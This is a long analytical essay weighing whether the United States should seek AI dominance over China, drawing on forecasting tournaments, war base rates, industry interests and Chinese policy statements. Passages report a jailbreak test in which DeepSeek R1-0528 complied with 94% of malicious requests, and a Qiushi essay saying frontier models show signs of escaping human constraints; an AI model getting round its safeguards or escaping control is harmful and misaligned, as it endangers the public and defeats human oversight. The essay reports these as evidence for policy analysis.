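By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. On those questions, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant, while a sample of educated members of the public did far worse. Individually, neither superforecasters nor experts beat the simple rules of predicting no change or predicting that the trend would continue.

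Experts predicted AI progress better than superforecasters did, though both groups underestimated it. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI did reach it by then. Across four such measures, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for experts.

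The experts' higher estimates of extinction don't necessarily deserve more trust. The domain experts were also too optimistic about green technology, and more so than the superforecasters. They expected hydrogen from renewable power to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. A general tendency to expect fast technological change would have produced both this error and their forecasts of AI progress. A person can also be right about how fast AI will improve at mathematics and wrong about whether it will turn on its makers. When the institute compared participants' accuracy with their estimates of risk by 2100, it found correlations close to zero.

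Waiting will not do much to show whose estimates are more credible either. Suppose there is no AI catastrophe of the size the tournament asked about by 2100. Superforecasters gave that outcome a probability of 97.87%, and AI experts gave it 88%. Someone who had thought the two groups equally credible would then favour the superforecasters by only 53 to 47. A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence for the experts, but it would come too late to be of use. Testing forecasters on rare events requires many such events, and a civilisation has at most a few chances to destroy itself.

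### Who answers

Survey results depend on who agrees to take part. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists selection among the main weaknesses of expert surveys, along with question wording and anchoring on the first number a respondent sees. A commenter on the online discussion *Tetlock on low AI xrisk* suspected that experts already worried about AI are more likely to volunteer, which would make the tournament's expert median too high. The same commenter noted that some excellent forecasters outside the tournament gave much higher estimates than its superforecasters. Staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the 2023 experiment, and others in the effective altruism movement recommended that experiment's concerned participants. This is a reasonable way to find people who disagree, but it means the 20% figure reflects the views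 of people firmly worried about AI, not those of experts in general.

A survey question's wording can also mislead the people who run the survey. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its first LEAP report after readers pointed out an error involving a question that asked panellists to predict the panel's own later judgement, as the comments under the institute's *Introducing LEAP* show.

Commercial interest is the more obvious worry, since AI companies gain if governments believe that AI is powerful and that rivals must not get it first. Industry professionals made up 57 of the 277 experts in the 2025 round, about a fifth. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports no systematic difference between their forecasts and those of other experts. This is mildly reassuring, but those early rounds covered AI's progress and its effects on work and science, not catastrophe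 or China. Ordinary industry professionals also do not represent the few executives who argue publicly for an American lead.

Researchers at the University of Queensland and MIT FutureTech (2026) ran a survey on AI risk in which they removed names and reported answers only in aggregate, partly to limit the influence of individual interests. Anonymity removes the temptation to please an employer, but it cannot correct a convenient belief that the respondent sincerely holds.

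The choice of group can decide whether dominance or parity comes out better. The worked example began with a benefit of 0.010 and a harm of 0.002 from dominance itself. On those figures, parity is better only if seeking dominance adds more than 0.8 percentage points to the risk of extinction. That is impossible if the total risk in a race is the superforecasters' 0.38%. With the AI experts' 3%, parity is better if racing accounts for a little over a quarter of the risk, and with the concerned group's 20%, it is better if racing accounts for more than 4% of it. After eight weeks of organised argument, participants still did not agree on which of these totals is closest to the truth.

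### From a base rate to a forecast of war

Over the last five centuries, the great powers have fought one another about twice a century, which gives forecasters a base rate. Stephen Clare, a researcher on great-power conflict, turned this into a forecast by comparing two hypotheses. The first is that the risk of a great-power war is still about 2% a year. The second is that something has reduced it since 1945, by an assumed 80%, to 0.4% a year. He initially gave the first a weight of 65% and the second 35%, then adjusted the weights for the 77 years from 1945 to 2022, in which he counted no such war.

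| | Constant risk | Lasting decline |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of war in one year | 2% | 0.4% |
| Chance of 77 years without war | 0.98⁷⁷ = 21% | 0.996⁷⁷ = 73% |
| Weight before considering those years | 65% | 35% |
| Weight multiplied by chance of peace | 0.137 | 0.257 |
| Weight afterwards | 35% | 65% |
| Chance of at least one war in the next 77 years | 79% | 27% |

Dividing each product by the sum of the two gives the new weights, so the weight on constant risk is 0.137 ÷ 0.394, or 35%. The forecast is the weighted average of the last row, 0.35 × 79% + 0.65 × 27%, or about 45% by the end of the century. Starting with 80% on constant risk raises the forecast to 55%, and starting with 40% lowers it to 35%.

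The forecast seems to change little with the starting weights, but it's more sensitive to what counts as a great-power war. Clare describes the Korean War as the last in which soldiers of competing great powers fought each other, and it ended in 1953, within his 77 peaceful years. If Korea counts, the record is one war in 77 years instead of none. The same method then gives constant risk a probability of about 73% and another war by 2100 a probability of about 65%. Whether Korea counts depends on whether China was a great power in 1950, and that judgement moves the answer by 20 points, twice the range on either side that Clare allowed for his starting weights.

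Clare estimated the size of a war separately from its likelihood, using a model by the political scientist Bear Braumoeller. In that model, any war has about a 1 in 200 chance of causing some 30 million battle deaths, twice as many as in the Second World War, and a 3 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone. Clare doubled the chance of extinction because battle deaths exclude civilians. At the historical rate of one war every two years, there would be about 38 wars in 77 years, with a combined 2.3% chance of extinction. If war has declined, and large escalations have become rarer too, the chance is about 0.2%. A weighted average of the two is roughly 1%.

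Five members of Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, reviewed these numbers. They put the chance of a great-power war this century at 23.5% and of extinction through war at 0.1%, a tenth of Clare's figure, because they thought killing everyone in a war would be extremely hard. Clare has since agreed that his method probably overstates the risk of the very largest wars. It fits a curve to known wars and extends it to wars far larger than any so far, but in other kinds of disaster the largest events are often rarer than such a curve implies.

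The low end of this range is a problem for the case for dominance. Cutting the risk of war by 10 percentage points would remove less than a quarter of Clare's 45%, but more than two-fifths of Samotsvety's 23.5%. Most of the benefit would also have to come from preventing wars that humanity would survive.

### Whether war has declined

Clare's two hypotheses correspond to a long dispute among people who study war. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* that violence has fallen over the long run and that the peace among great powers since 1945 reflects real changes. Supporters of this view cite nuclear weapons, trade, international institutions and democracy as causes.

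The statisticians Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb objected that war deaths are too unevenly distributed to reveal such a trend. Most wars are small, but a rare enormous one can kill more people than all the others together. An average over several quiet decades may be far below the long-run average just because no enormous war happened in that time. Aaron Clauset modelled the sizes and timing of wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and found the long peace unremarkable given this pattern. It would have to last another 100 to 140 years to be statistically significant evidence of a change.

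In *Only the Dead*, Braumoeller measured how often states used force against each other, counting only clashes in which both sides fired and adjusting for how likely each pair of countries was to come into conflict. He found that the Cold War was more violent by this measure than any earlier period since 1800 except the world wars, and that the rate fell around the end of the twentieth century. He found no clear trend in how deadly wars became once they began.

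Braumoeller's data are biased toward that conclusion. He relied on the Correlates of War dataset, which includes only 23 states in 1816, nearly all of them European, and Europe was then beginning an unusually peaceful few decades. Another dataset, with looser criteria, includes 135. He was therefore comparing a peaceful part of the world in the early nineteenth century with the whole world in the late twentieth, and a fuller count might well show a decline.

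None of these findings rules out a decline. Clauset's shows that 77 years is too short a period to prove much, so someone with good independent reasons to believe that nuclear weapons prevent war can reasonably keep believing it. The case for a decline therefore depends mostly on such reasons, and some apply better than others to the United States and China. Democracies hardly ever fight each other, but China is not a democracy. Trade helps somewhat, and the political scientists Bruce Russett and John Oneal estimated in 2003 that its growth between the two countries had cut their risk of conflict by 27%. That is too little to explain seven decades of peace, and world trade was also at a record high just before war broke out in 1914.

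That leaves nuclear deterrence as probably the best explanation, and a decisive advantage in AI would remove that deterrence. If Aschenbrenner is right that superintelligence could defeat it, the years since 1945 are a poor guide to the years in which a state approaches that point, because deterrence would then be failing. An advocate can still argue that war would become very unlikely once one state was unbeatable. The nuclear age provides no evidence either way, since no state has held such an advantage over a nuclear-armed rival.

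### How far ahead political experts can see

Long-range political forecasts have had one modest test. In 1988 and 1997 Tetlock asked specialists and well-educated generalists how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and in 1997 he also asked about border changes. By 2022 he could score the answers. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues found in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023) that nuclear specialists predicted the spread of nuclear weapons clearly better than generalists did, and better than a rule that simply applied the overall rate of change. Expertise gave no advantage on borders. Forecasts on both topics were less accurate the further ahead they looked, and accuracy fell about two and a half times as fast for borders.

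This is some evidence that long-range forecasting isn't hopeless, but it rests on 13 forecasters in the first round and 34 in the second, who spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock had also chosen subjects that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance, whereas the politics of superintelligence changes very quickly.

In 1997 he added a question about war, asking how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat:

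| Average forecast in 1997 | Within 10 years | 25 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear specialists | 5% | 11% | 29% | 40% |
| Others | 13% | 18% | 30% | 42% |

A constant yearly risk p gives a total risk of 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ over n years. The specialists' figures for 10, 25 and 100 years all correspond to about 0.5% a year, so they were at least consistent. The others raised their estimates too little as the period lengthened, so their answers imply 1.4% a year over a decade but only 0.5% a year over a century.

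The specialists scored better over the first 25 years because no one used a nuclear weapon in combat. They would have scored worse if a war had broken out, and one period without nuclear use is little evidence of which group judged the risk more accurately. The two groups agree over the longer periods anyway. Differences between individual forecasters mainly reflected their theories of deterrence. Those who thought deterrence fragile gave much higher probabilities of nuclear use, with a correlation of 0.77 over the hundred-year period. A forecaster's probability of war, however precise, therefore largely restates an opinion about deterrence and gives an argument about deterrence little independent support.

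### What people expect now

Some recent surveys are much gloomier than the historical record. At the end of 2025 the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, surveyed 447 strategists and foresight specialists from 72 countries, about half of them American citizens. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 40% expected a world war within ten years, and that 43% of those expected it to start over Taiwan or in the East or South China Seas. Seventy percent thought China would try to take Taiwan by force within ten years, up from 50% two years earlier.

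These figures are shares of respondents, though readers easily mistake them for probabilities. The same survey result can reflect very different average forecasts. If the 40% who expect a world war think it 60% likely and everyone else thinks it 10% likely, the average forecast is 30%. If those two figures are 90% and 40%, the average is 60%. Clare's method gives about 9% for a great-power war in the first ten years of his forecast. Either the strategists see something new in present events that an average over centuries misses, or people who study danger for a living tend to expect it. The survey doesn't show which explanation is right, though the rise of 20 points in two years suggests that respondents react to the news.

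Other recent forecasts cover narrower events than war between the United States and China. Experts surveyed by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American foreign policy institute, put the chance of a crisis between China and Taiwan in 2026 at 50% or higher, but a crisis can end without fighting. In late 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* included whether China would invade, blockade or attack Taiwan's main island within six months. Any of these would be an act of war but might not involve the United States, and six months is too short a period for a choice about AI policy. The question closest to the argument for dominance is *Five years after AGI, will there have been a World War III?* on the forecasting site Metaculus. In 2024, 36 forecasters gave a median of 10%, but that was a small group and the forecast is now old.

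### The forecast that is missing

An advocate of dominance needs to know how the risks of misalignment and war would differ if one nation dominated AI, and hardly any published forecast addresses this. CFR came close in the spring of 2026 with a survey that drew 362 responses from people with knowledge of foreign policy and AI. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* (Brandt and Segal, 2026) reports that 46% expected only two or three actors to be able to build the most advanced AI in 2035, while 54% expected dozens. Respondents also thought that AI in military systems makes great-power conflict more likely, because machines may escape control, cyberattacks may come faster and leaders may decide in haste. But the published results do not give separate estimates of the risk of war for a concentrated world and a dispersed one, and two or three actors could be evenly matched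 or include one dominant country. More than half of respondents thought a US-China conflict would concentrate AI further, so a correlation between concentration and war would not show which causes the other.

Researchers know how to ask conditional questions. The LEAP survey asked for forecasts under slow and rapid progress. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to produce 75 questions whose answers would most change estimates of AI risk. A survey could ask for the chance of a great-power war by 2040 if the United States holds a two-year or a two-month lead in 2032, with a separate estimate for each.

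Even that wording would make dominance look better than it should, because it would leave out every failed attempt at a two-year lead. The estimates have to be conditional on the policy chosen, for example by comparing the risk if Washington decides next year to seek a decisive advantage with the risk if it decides to seek an agreement with Beijing.

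## Who describes the Chinese threat, what they gain and what the evidence shows

None of those surveys asked how likely China is to gain a decisive advantage in AI and use it. Americans who want to judge that probability mostly depend on descriptions of China from technology companies, investors and officials, many of whom gain when people believe them.

In April 2026 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the University of Cambridge who studies AI risk, published *When the Chips Are Down*, a history of how people have described the Chinese threat, with Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. Liu, a journalist, presented much of the material in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. She follows the claim that the United States and China are racing for AI supremacy from 2017 into Donald Trump's second term, and compares what people said with the contracts, investments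 and laws they wanted at the time. This method can show that a claim was convenient for the speaker, but not that the speaker disbelieved it. It also cannot show that the claim changed anyone's decision, because Liu has no comparison group of companies that gave the same warnings and got nothing.

Transformer, which Hashim edits, has an interest too. Its main funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which also backs work on catastrophic risks from AI and funds the centre where Liu is a resident journalist. People who worry about losing control of AI often want regulation and international agreements, and the supposed race with China is a common argument against both. Liu nevertheless names Coefficient Giving as a backer of two research institutes, RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that helped to persuade the Biden administration that the first country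 to reach AGI would gain lasting dominance.

American fear of Chinese AI began in 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The defence contractor Booz Allen and a Washington think tank responded with a sponsored magazine article that likened the AI competition with China to the space race. A year later Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, testifying to the Senate about a scandal over users' personal data, argued that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind their Chinese competitors.

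### Contractors, laboratories, investors and officials

Companies that sell to the armed forces have made the claim most starkly. Alex Karp, chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, has argued that either America or its adversaries China and Russia will own AI. Alexandr Wang, as head of the data company Scale AI, told a congressional subcommittee that China was outspending the United States on AI by three to one. Both companies wanted the Pentagon to spend more, and its annual budget request for AI grew from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale won a $249 million defence contract in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. In January 2025, the day after attending Trump's inauguration, Wang ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America had to win "the AI War".

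Scale was already selling to the Pentagon by then, so the advertisement was as much a way to protect existing business as to win more. The warnings may have helped win the earlier contracts, but the Pentagon had its own reasons to buy AI. Wang's ratio certainly does not describe total investment today. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin puts American technology companies' planned spending on AI at more than $800 billion a year and calls China's construction of AI infrastructure a fraction of America's.

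OpenAI has used the claim since 2017. According to a *New Yorker* report that Liu cites, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that year that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. In 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, wrote in The Wire China that they saw no sign of a major investment in such a project.

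OpenAI made the argument again in 2025, when the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI Action Plan. OpenAI's submission mentioned China more than 30 times and in every proposal, including those for faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules for training data. Access to more data might well improve American models, but it would benefit OpenAI even if China were not racing. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes submissions by Google and Anthropic that also appealed to international competition.

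Anthropic's main request is for tighter export controls on chips, which would hold back Chinese companies whose models, according to Graylin, cost about a tenth as much to use. The policy predates the company's campaign for it. Liu cites a report that traced the controls of October 2022 to a small group of officials, including Tarun Chhabra, who now works for Anthropic. Chhabra evidently did not adopt his opinion to please Anthropic, but a company can also benefit from hiring people who already agree with it. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, complains in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that many of the people best qualified to criticise Anthropic's paper either work there or hope to.

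Anthropic also differs from the other companies in warning that AI itself may escape control. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) observes that many leading participants want to believe both in this danger, which calls for slower development and worldwide cooperation, and in a race, which calls for speed. Amodei reconciles the two by asking democracies to slow down only as far as their lead permits. Krasodomski (2026), of the London think tank Chatham House, advises readers in *Is AI really getting out of control?* to take Anthropic's warning seriously, but not to let it become a pretext for entrenching American laboratories or escalating the rivalry with Beijing.

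The investor Aschenbrenner published his argument shortly before setting up his fund. His essays called for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and electricity supply, and the fund invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. The order of events is consistent with his believing the forecast and betting on it, but he has since profited whenever the argument has persuaded someone to build more.

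The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz gains from light regulation of the companies it invests in. In an essay opposing safety regulation, its co-founder Marc Andreessen called Chinese global dominance the greatest single risk of AI. In 2024 the firm paid for a website opposing a California bill that would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before release. The website warned that the bill would let China take the lead. In August 2025 the firm and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched a political fund that has raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that would help China gain AI superiority. The warnings about China thus appeared when there was a particular law to defeat. Lawfare reports that a trade association, a lobbyist and paid advertisements made the same argument during the campaign for a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI.

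Government officials stand to gain authority and larger budgets. Officials under Joe Biden used the danger from China to justify restricting chip sales. In January 2025, Axios reported that they had privately described calculating every move to keep China from getting there first. The Trump administration uses the same danger to justify removing regulations, building data centres faster and buying more AI, especially for the military. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from the European research centre CERRE, concludes that Washington now asserts influence over the whole AI industry, primarily in the name of winning the race, and that this brings American policy closer to China's.

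Some of Trump's officials also had ties to companies with a stake in the outcome. His former AI adviser David Sacks is an investor in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI, and his technology adviser Michael Kratsios was a managing director at Scale. But politicians were already partly receptive to the companies' arguments. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, identifies an "AI nationalism", the belief that American companies do necessary work that promotes the country's values and interests.

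### Who gains from denying the threat

The dispute over chip exports shows how varied these interests are. The table lists the positions that Liu and Anthropic report and the most obvious gain for each party.

| Party | Position on US chip controls | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | They should be tighter | Weaker Chinese competitors |
| Nvidia | They are misguided | Chip sales to China |
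| A trade council that includes Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | They should not be strengthened | Freer trade for its members |
| Chinese officials and state media | They are futile | An end to the controls |
| Executives of Chinese AI companies | They do serious damage | Access to American chips |

Nvidia accepts that there is a contest with China and argues that America wins it by selling its technology to the world. David Sacks agreed, and preferred Chinese AI running on American chips to China having to develop its own. But Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) reports that national-security experts were angry when Trump let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chip to China. Nvidia and Anthropic both start from the premise of a contest with China and reach opposite policies, because Anthropic gives priority to having the most capable models and Nvidia to the widest use of American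 technology.

Beijing gains if foreigners believe that Americans invented the Chinese threat. On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei called for a slowdown, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman condemned "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), published in the state-run *Global Times*, reported this alongside interviews with Chinese analysts who blamed American anxiety for crowding out work on safety. The article omits the Chinese military's and police's use of AI, but it quotes real American statements that support the analysts. Asked whether the industry should slow down or face tighter rules, Trump replied that the United States was leading China and that whoever won the AI race "wins".

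Anthropic suspects that Chinese officials call the controls futile to influence American policy, and points to Chinese executives who contradict them. One described the effect of supplying restricted American chips to China as "huge, really huge". Executives know more than officials about what their engineers lack, but they also want the chips. Graylin, who thinks the controls are too broad, has spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China. He concedes that the controls serve legitimate purposes and that governments may have intelligence he has not seen.

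The two governments' actions are better evidence than their statements. If both believed that advanced chips would decide who rules the world, Washington would block their sale to China and Beijing would buy as many as it could. Instead, the Trump administration conditionally agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chip to China, and the Chinese government then required companies to get approval before buying it. Graylin cites remarks by the US commerce secretary suggesting that Nvidia had sold none. Rendall and colleagues see the repeated loosening of export controls as a sign that Washington has not consistently acted as if it were in a race.

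Each government may have had another reason, such as Nvidia's revenue or the growth of Chinese chipmakers, but a state that thought its survival was at stake would hardly put either first. Chinese companies, by contrast, are plainly eager for computing power, whatever their government intends. Anthropic cites a case in which American prosecutors charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers containing advanced chips to China, and reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres.

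### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction* makes the strongest case against the usual American account. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he calls the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He doesn't deny that the two countries compete in AI. In 2025, he and Loke wrote that American companies are racing one another to AGI and using China to justify it.

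Liu, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke rely mainly on four kinds of evidence:

- China's most comprehensive AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through existing industries, with economic growth and an ageing population as its most urgent concerns.
- The 15th Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, mentions general AI only as something whose "development paths" the country will explore. The Chinese term is closer to "general-purpose AI" and suggests a widely useful tool more than a machine that matches people at everything.
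- Chinese developers spend much less. Zhipu, one of the leading ones, had raised about $2 billion including its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.
- Beijing has made no concerted attempt to bring the country's computing power together, which Liu considers necessary for a serious state project to build AGI.

The official documents are good evidence of what Beijing tells its ministries and companies to do. China's main planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, and Anthropic also describes AI+ as a programme for adoption. A secret programme would not appear in such documents, but it would need data centres so large that they would be hard to hide. The Five-Year Plan goes further than AI+ because it mentions general AI, though cautiously.

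The comparison of spending is less convincing because it sets one young Chinese company against the largest backer of an American one, and leaves out Alibaba and ByteDance, which can pay for research from their other businesses. A shortage of chips would also keep spending low whatever the government wanted. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, told Liu that a strategy of adoption suits a country with fewer advanced chips, strong industry and plentiful data. An advocate of export controls can reply that the controls are therefore working, and that China's aims might grow if it had more chips. Low spending doesn't show whether China wants superintelligence, since a country that wanted it but lacked the means to pursue it would also spend little.

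China has not pooled its companies' computing, which is strong evidence against a state project. But American companies are pursuing AGI even though no American government has pooled their computers, and several Chinese chief executives, including those of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, say they want to pursue it too. Graylin describes the Chinese companies as fierce commercial rivals, and says that neither government knew much about what DeepSeek had developed before it became famous in January 2025. He adds that the Chinese state can direct such companies when it thinks a critical national interest is at stake. A Chinese company could therefore reach AGI without a national race, and the party could then take control of the system.

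China is also close to the frontier despite its lower spending. Graylin estimates that the American lead in models has shrunk to two or three months, down from 12 to 14, while Anthropic says the lead is at least several months. If the Chinese government decided to race, it would therefore not start far behind.

Some of this evidence is becoming outdated. In 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke reported that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent. In November 2026 *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), which surveys recent Chinese statements, reported that the heads of Chinese laboratories were talking openly about AI that improves itself. Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs's impression is that Chinese companies now believe in AGI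 but not yet in superintelligence. They may soon believe in superintelligence too, since self-improvement is the usual route to it from AGI in Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's arguments.

American talk of a race may push China into one. When the Trump administration released its AI Action Plan in July 2025, the China specialist Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai. A Chinese participant there said that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who argue for safety measures. This is only one anecdote, but it supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument that the fiction of a race is dangerous because it may be self-fulfilling.

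### Surveillance, weapons and weak safeguards

Anthropic has more direct evidence about how the Chinese state uses AI now. In Xinjiang, security agencies have combined facial recognition, biometric records and communications monitoring to repress ethnic minorities. China has also exported surveillance technology that helps other autocrats stifle dissent. Its military buys commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and assist with cyberattacks. Its strategists hope AI will help them catch up with the American armed forces and then overtake them.

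The evidence from Xinjiang bears on q, the badness of rival domination, because it makes it hard to believe that Chinese rule would be benign, at least toward people the party regards as a threat. The military evidence is less specific to China. Graylin cites reports that the United States used an Anthropic model to plan recent operations against Iran, so the use of AI in war does not distinguish the two countries. A wish to overtake the strongest military is a serious matter for Taiwan and the United States, but it is a much smaller ambition than world domination.

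Ding doubts that a strong Chinese AI industry would spread repression to countries whose governments don't already want it. He cites two internet scholars who argue that people made a similar mistake in reverse when they expected the internet to make China, Russia and Iran democratic. Anthropic's wording is partly consistent with his view, since it describes the exports as helping rulers who were already autocrats. The exports could still make those rulers much harder to remove.

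Anthropic's third concern is weak safety practice at Chinese laboratories. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results by 2025, and none had disclosed testing whether its models would help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When a US government testing centre used a common technique for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models. Chinese companies also often release their models for anyone to download, which lets users remove any safeguards.

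These tests measure how easily a criminal or terrorist could misuse a model, not whether a much more capable Chinese system would pursue goals of its own. They also have little to do with Chinese domination, because a model that anyone can download gives Beijing no exclusive power, although it may endanger everybody. The results are more relevant to whether Chinese developers could be trusted to build superintelligence first, and on that question they support Anthropic. They also give the United States a reason to seek shared safety standards with China. A policy of keeping ahead does not by itself provide those standards.

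Anthropic also argues that if a Chinese laboratory had been first to build a model as good at finding software flaws as its Mythos Preview, the Chinese Communist Party would have had first access to it. Ding partly agrees. He says a Chinese regulation on reporting security flaws to the government might have that effect, though it is unclear who has to report and how serious a flaw has to be. He is not convinced that such models will help attackers more than defenders.

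### Beijing's warning about an intelligence explosion

Chinese officials had begun to discuss loss of control over AI before the latest American warnings. AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported in September that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the risks that worry Anthropic's researchers. The plainest statement came on 16 November in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI worldwide. 青原 (Qing Yuan, 2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan added that in an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations, and that this could even threaten humanity's survival.

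Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to jacquesthibs. The passage may express the journal's view rather than a change of policy, and the essay does not call for slower development. Some Chinese readers also take the key phrase more loosely, to mean a burst of intelligence. But Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), a shorter version published on the journal's website on 27 November, repeats the passage word for word, so the editors evidently stood by it.

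The warning also serves Chinese interests. If AI threatens everyone and no country can manage the danger alone, the United States has less justification for restricting chip exports. Qing Yuan also attacks unnamed countries for repeated unilateral export controls and for forming exclusive clubs outside the United Nations, and says that this has destroyed the trust needed for joint risk assessments and limits on military AI. Amodei's September essay likewise describes a danger to all humanity and derives from it a policy that favours his own side.

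The *Qiushi* essay weakens two opposite beliefs about China. Americans who say that nobody in Beijing cares about losing control of AI now have to explain why the party's journal published a warning about it. Critics of the race narrative can no longer rely on the claim that Chinese leaders regard superintelligence as American science fiction. A government that believes in an intelligence explosion has a reason to seek an agreement, because it might lose control of its own systems, but it also has a reason to race if it thinks it can keep control and fears that the United States will reach one first. Qing Yuan recommends cooperation and does not mention racing. This is only modest evidence that China favors an agreement, because a government planning to race would be unlikely to announce it in a journal.

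### Ding's objection: power follows adoption

Ding accepts that the countries compete, but argues that Anthropic has misunderstood how a technology makes a nation powerful. In his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* he studied more than ten technologies with uses throughout the economy, such as electricity, and found that each took a long time to spread. Electricity took decades to transform armed forces, mainly through communications, transport and logistics rather than spectacular weapons. Anthropic asserts that a government could deploy a new AI capability within weeks. Ding says its source is a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where he thinks commentators have exaggerated the role of AI in drones.

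If Ding is right, the country with the best model in 2028 gains little from it for years, and several harms of export controls become more important. The controls encourage China to develop its own advanced chips and to arrange its supply chains so that later controls won't work. Someone who expects AI to take ten years, rather than two, to decide the balance of power can't ignore these effects. Ding also notes that Amodei predicted in January 2025 that transformative AI would arrive in 2026 or 2027, whereas Anthropic's paper of May 2026 puts it in 2028. That revision is small and doesn't show that the technology will always be two years away.

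One reader objected that Ding hardly considers the possibility that AI will improve enormously in a short time by helping to build its successors. Ding does mention it, and answers with an experiment at OpenAI in which three engineers built a product without writing any code by hand. For a while they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor work, and they had to reorganise their jobs around supervising it. Ding argues that a whole economy or army would need far longer to make such changes. The example is fair evidence about organisations that depend on people, but weaker evidence about AI that could also take over the supervision, as Aschenbrenner expects.

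His argument also applies better to some uses of AI than to others. The US military can take more than a year to approve a model for secret work, Graylin says, and the model it reportedly used to plan the Iran operations was 20 months old. This is the slow adoption that Ding describes. Hacking needs much less reorganisation, because a small team can use a new model against systems that others have already built. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers, using Mythos Preview, fixed more security flaws in one month than in all of 2025. Attackers with the same model could presumably have searched for those flaws just as quickly. A short lead could therefore be valuable for cyberattacks but make little difference to factories or armies.

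Ding and Graylin both reject the idea of a decisive lead in models, but they disagree about which country is better at using AI. Ding sees a "diffusion deficit" in China, where businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate. Graylin thinks China is ahead, citing its 54% share of the world's new industrial robots, a chatbot with over 100 million daily users, and government agencies that approve new models faster than the Pentagon does. These figures measure different things, so both men may be partly right. If Ding is right, China would struggle to turn even the best model into power over other countries, but if Graylin is right, it could gain a good deal of power with models that are just good enough, and an American lead in models would do little to prevent that.

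### What China would do with a decisive advantage

The probability of rival domination is the probability that China gains a decisive advantage multiplied by the probability that it then uses that advantage. If, for illustration, China has a 10% chance of gaining one under parity, and the chance of its using it is somewhere between 20% and 90%, the risk is between 2% and 9%. Someone who halves the first number because of evidence about China's present aims would put the risk between 1% and 4.5%. Better knowledge of Chinese plans and budgets can therefore lower both ends of the range, but the high estimate is still 4.5 times the low one. The same evidence limits Δr, since seeking dominance cannot remove more of this risk than there is under parity.

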